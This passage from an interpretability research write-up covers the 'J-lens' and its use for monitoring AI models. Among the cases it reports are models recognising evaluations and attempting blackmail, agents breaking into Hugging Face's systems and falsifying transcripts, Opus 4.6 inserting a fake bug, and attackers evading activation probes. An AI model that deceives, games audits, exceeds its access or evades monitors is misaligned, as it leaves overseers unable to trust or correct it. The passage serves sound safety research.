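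When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but it often ranked the new answer higher than before. This suggests that many of the failed swaps were in the right direction but too weak.

Swaps of number words never succeeded at normal strength. The model may compute with small numbers outside any shared store of concepts, or it may keep them in such a store along directions that the J-lens vectors miss. The arithmetic results don't show which is true, but they show that the vectors work for some numbers, since swapping 21 for 63 changed the answer as predicted.

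To separate the two possibilities, researchers could find a direction for "three" by averaging activations, without using the lens, and swap it for the direction for "four" in all four kinds of question. If this changed every answer correctly, the model would have a shared variable that the J-lens misses. If each kind of question needed its own direction, the model would probably have no shared variable for small numbers.

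### Limits that the developers acknowledge

**Concepts without a single token.** Because the J-lens lists only single tokens, "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a *template lens*. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a word without using it, for about 12,700 words, and recorded the activation just before the word would come. The direction for a word $w$ is

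$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation before $w$ and $\mu$ is the average over the other words. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how activations vary across all the passages, so multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word is. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these directions changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the first fragments of the two names with the J-lens did not. The template lens also worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. However, someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of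 an intermediate step.

**Relations between concepts.** The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a reading don't show that the model has connected them. This matters more for a reading like "user", "assistant" and "deceive", which doesn't show who is deceiving whom. An experimental *oracle lens* can help by using a trained model to propose phrases. At the end of an email in a blackmail scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". However, its phrases accounted for only 31 percent of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, measured after a rescaling.

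J-lens readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they contain such content in a form that the lens can't read. One experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model itself changes where the readings become clear. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a blend of the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This result doesn't rule out readable content in the earlier layers. The boundary may also be less clear in other models. Nanda found four or five partly overlapping bands of layers in Qwen 3.6 27B, whereas the original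 study found three blocks.

At some positions, people can't interpret the top words. These words could reflect noise from the averaging, concepts that no single token expresses, or real content that nobody recognises. The researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

The same information can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the task, and nobody knows what decides this. Some attention heads are known to help move content between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1 percent of heads that seemed most specialised in relaying J-lens directions, only 67 percent of the lens's top 25 words remained in the layers with the largest effect, compared with 86 percent when they switched off random heads. But this doesn't explain why the line length enters the J-space for one question and not for another.

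### Monitoring

The J-lens can reveal information useful to a safety team. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readings before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Nanda cautions that the intervention may have just stopped the model from writing such words, which alone would affect its later reasoning.

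Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. If training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it might become automatic, like breaking lines at the right width, and no longer pass through the J-space. A plan could also go undetected if it depended on a concept that has no single token. So suspicious readings are a reason to investigate, but their absence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

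The researchers also tested how much an AI investigator could learn from the J-lens. The investigator assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts, and a language model scored its work out of ten. With the J-lens, it did about as well as with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. One of the two was the conversation with the Russian answer, where it scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA. Unlike the NLA, the lens showed nothing specifically Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The comparison favours the NLA because the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study. The NLA could have been wrong about the early Russian content, in which case its absence from the lens readings was not an error.

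A model could also learn to avoid being read. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### Long agentic runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could not query the main model and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified.

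Access to the activations would have helped the investigators only if they had known where to look. Most of the methods in earlier sections read one activation at a time, and a long run produces millions. To compare the J-lens with an NLA on automated audits of Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues read only the start of each of the model's turns, which still gave about 94,000 positions. This misses anything that appears only later in a turn.

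Random sampling is not much better at finding rare content. If the relevant content appears at 20 of 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. Nanda suggests collecting the J-lens's top ten words at every token and layer and giving them to a language model. For 10,000 tokens and 14 layers, that would be 1.4 million words. Using a single layer would cut this to a manageable 100,000, but the list experiment showed that different layers can hold different concepts.

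Even reading every position would not show how information moves between them. A model can store something at one position and retrieve it through attention thousands of tokens later, without representing it at the positions in between. If "sabotage" appears in a reading and then vanishes, the model may have stopped using the idea, or it may retrieve the idea later. Telling these apart requires tracing what later positions attend to and why, which standard attribution graphs do not explain.

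Readings from longer tasks have been informative when people knew which moment to examine. In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens at the comma where the model changed its approach, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Researchers found these readings by hand in a transcript they already knew was suspicious.

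One advantage of long runs for monitoring is that models write down much of their reasoning. The mathematics results suggest that written steps reduce how much a model must hold in the J-space. If so, readings would be most useful for the decisions a model makes between written steps. Nanda expects these decisions to become more important as larger models do more reasoning without writing it down.

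### How to measure coverage

The experiments above mostly remove what the lens can read and check what the model can still do. To measure coverage, researchers would also need to do the reverse: keep only what the readings name, replace the rest of each activation with values from unrelated prompts, and see how much of the behaviour survives. If $s$ is the model's score on a task, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s_{\text{readings kept}} - s_{\text{nothing kept}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{nothing kept}}}$$

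Suppose a model normally gets 90 percent of the answers right, 10 percent when everything is replaced, and 50 percent when everything except the readings is replaced. Coverage is then (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or one half.

Removal can't measure coverage, because it tests what is necessary, as noising does, while coverage measures what is sufficient, as denoising does. If the model needs two components and the readings name only one, removing that one destroys every answer even though coverage is 0. The near-zero accuracy on two-hop questions after removal is therefore compatible with any coverage from 0 to 1.

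The replacement would have to start at the layer where the readings begin, because replacing everything earlier would erase the prompt. Mixing values from different prompts could also damage the model for reasons unrelated to missing content. Researchers could estimate this damage by keeping an equally large random part of the activation instead. The result would apply only to the task they tested, since the same lens could cover most of the computation for a two-hop question and almost none for a line break.

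For monitoring, the relevant number is instead how often the readings reveal a harmful behaviour before it happens, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Researchers could measure this by training models to misbehave in known ways and giving complete runs to investigators who don't know what to look for. They should train some models on the behaviour for much longer than others. If the readings revealed it early in training but not later, that would confirm the worry that a behaviour can leave the J-space after long training.
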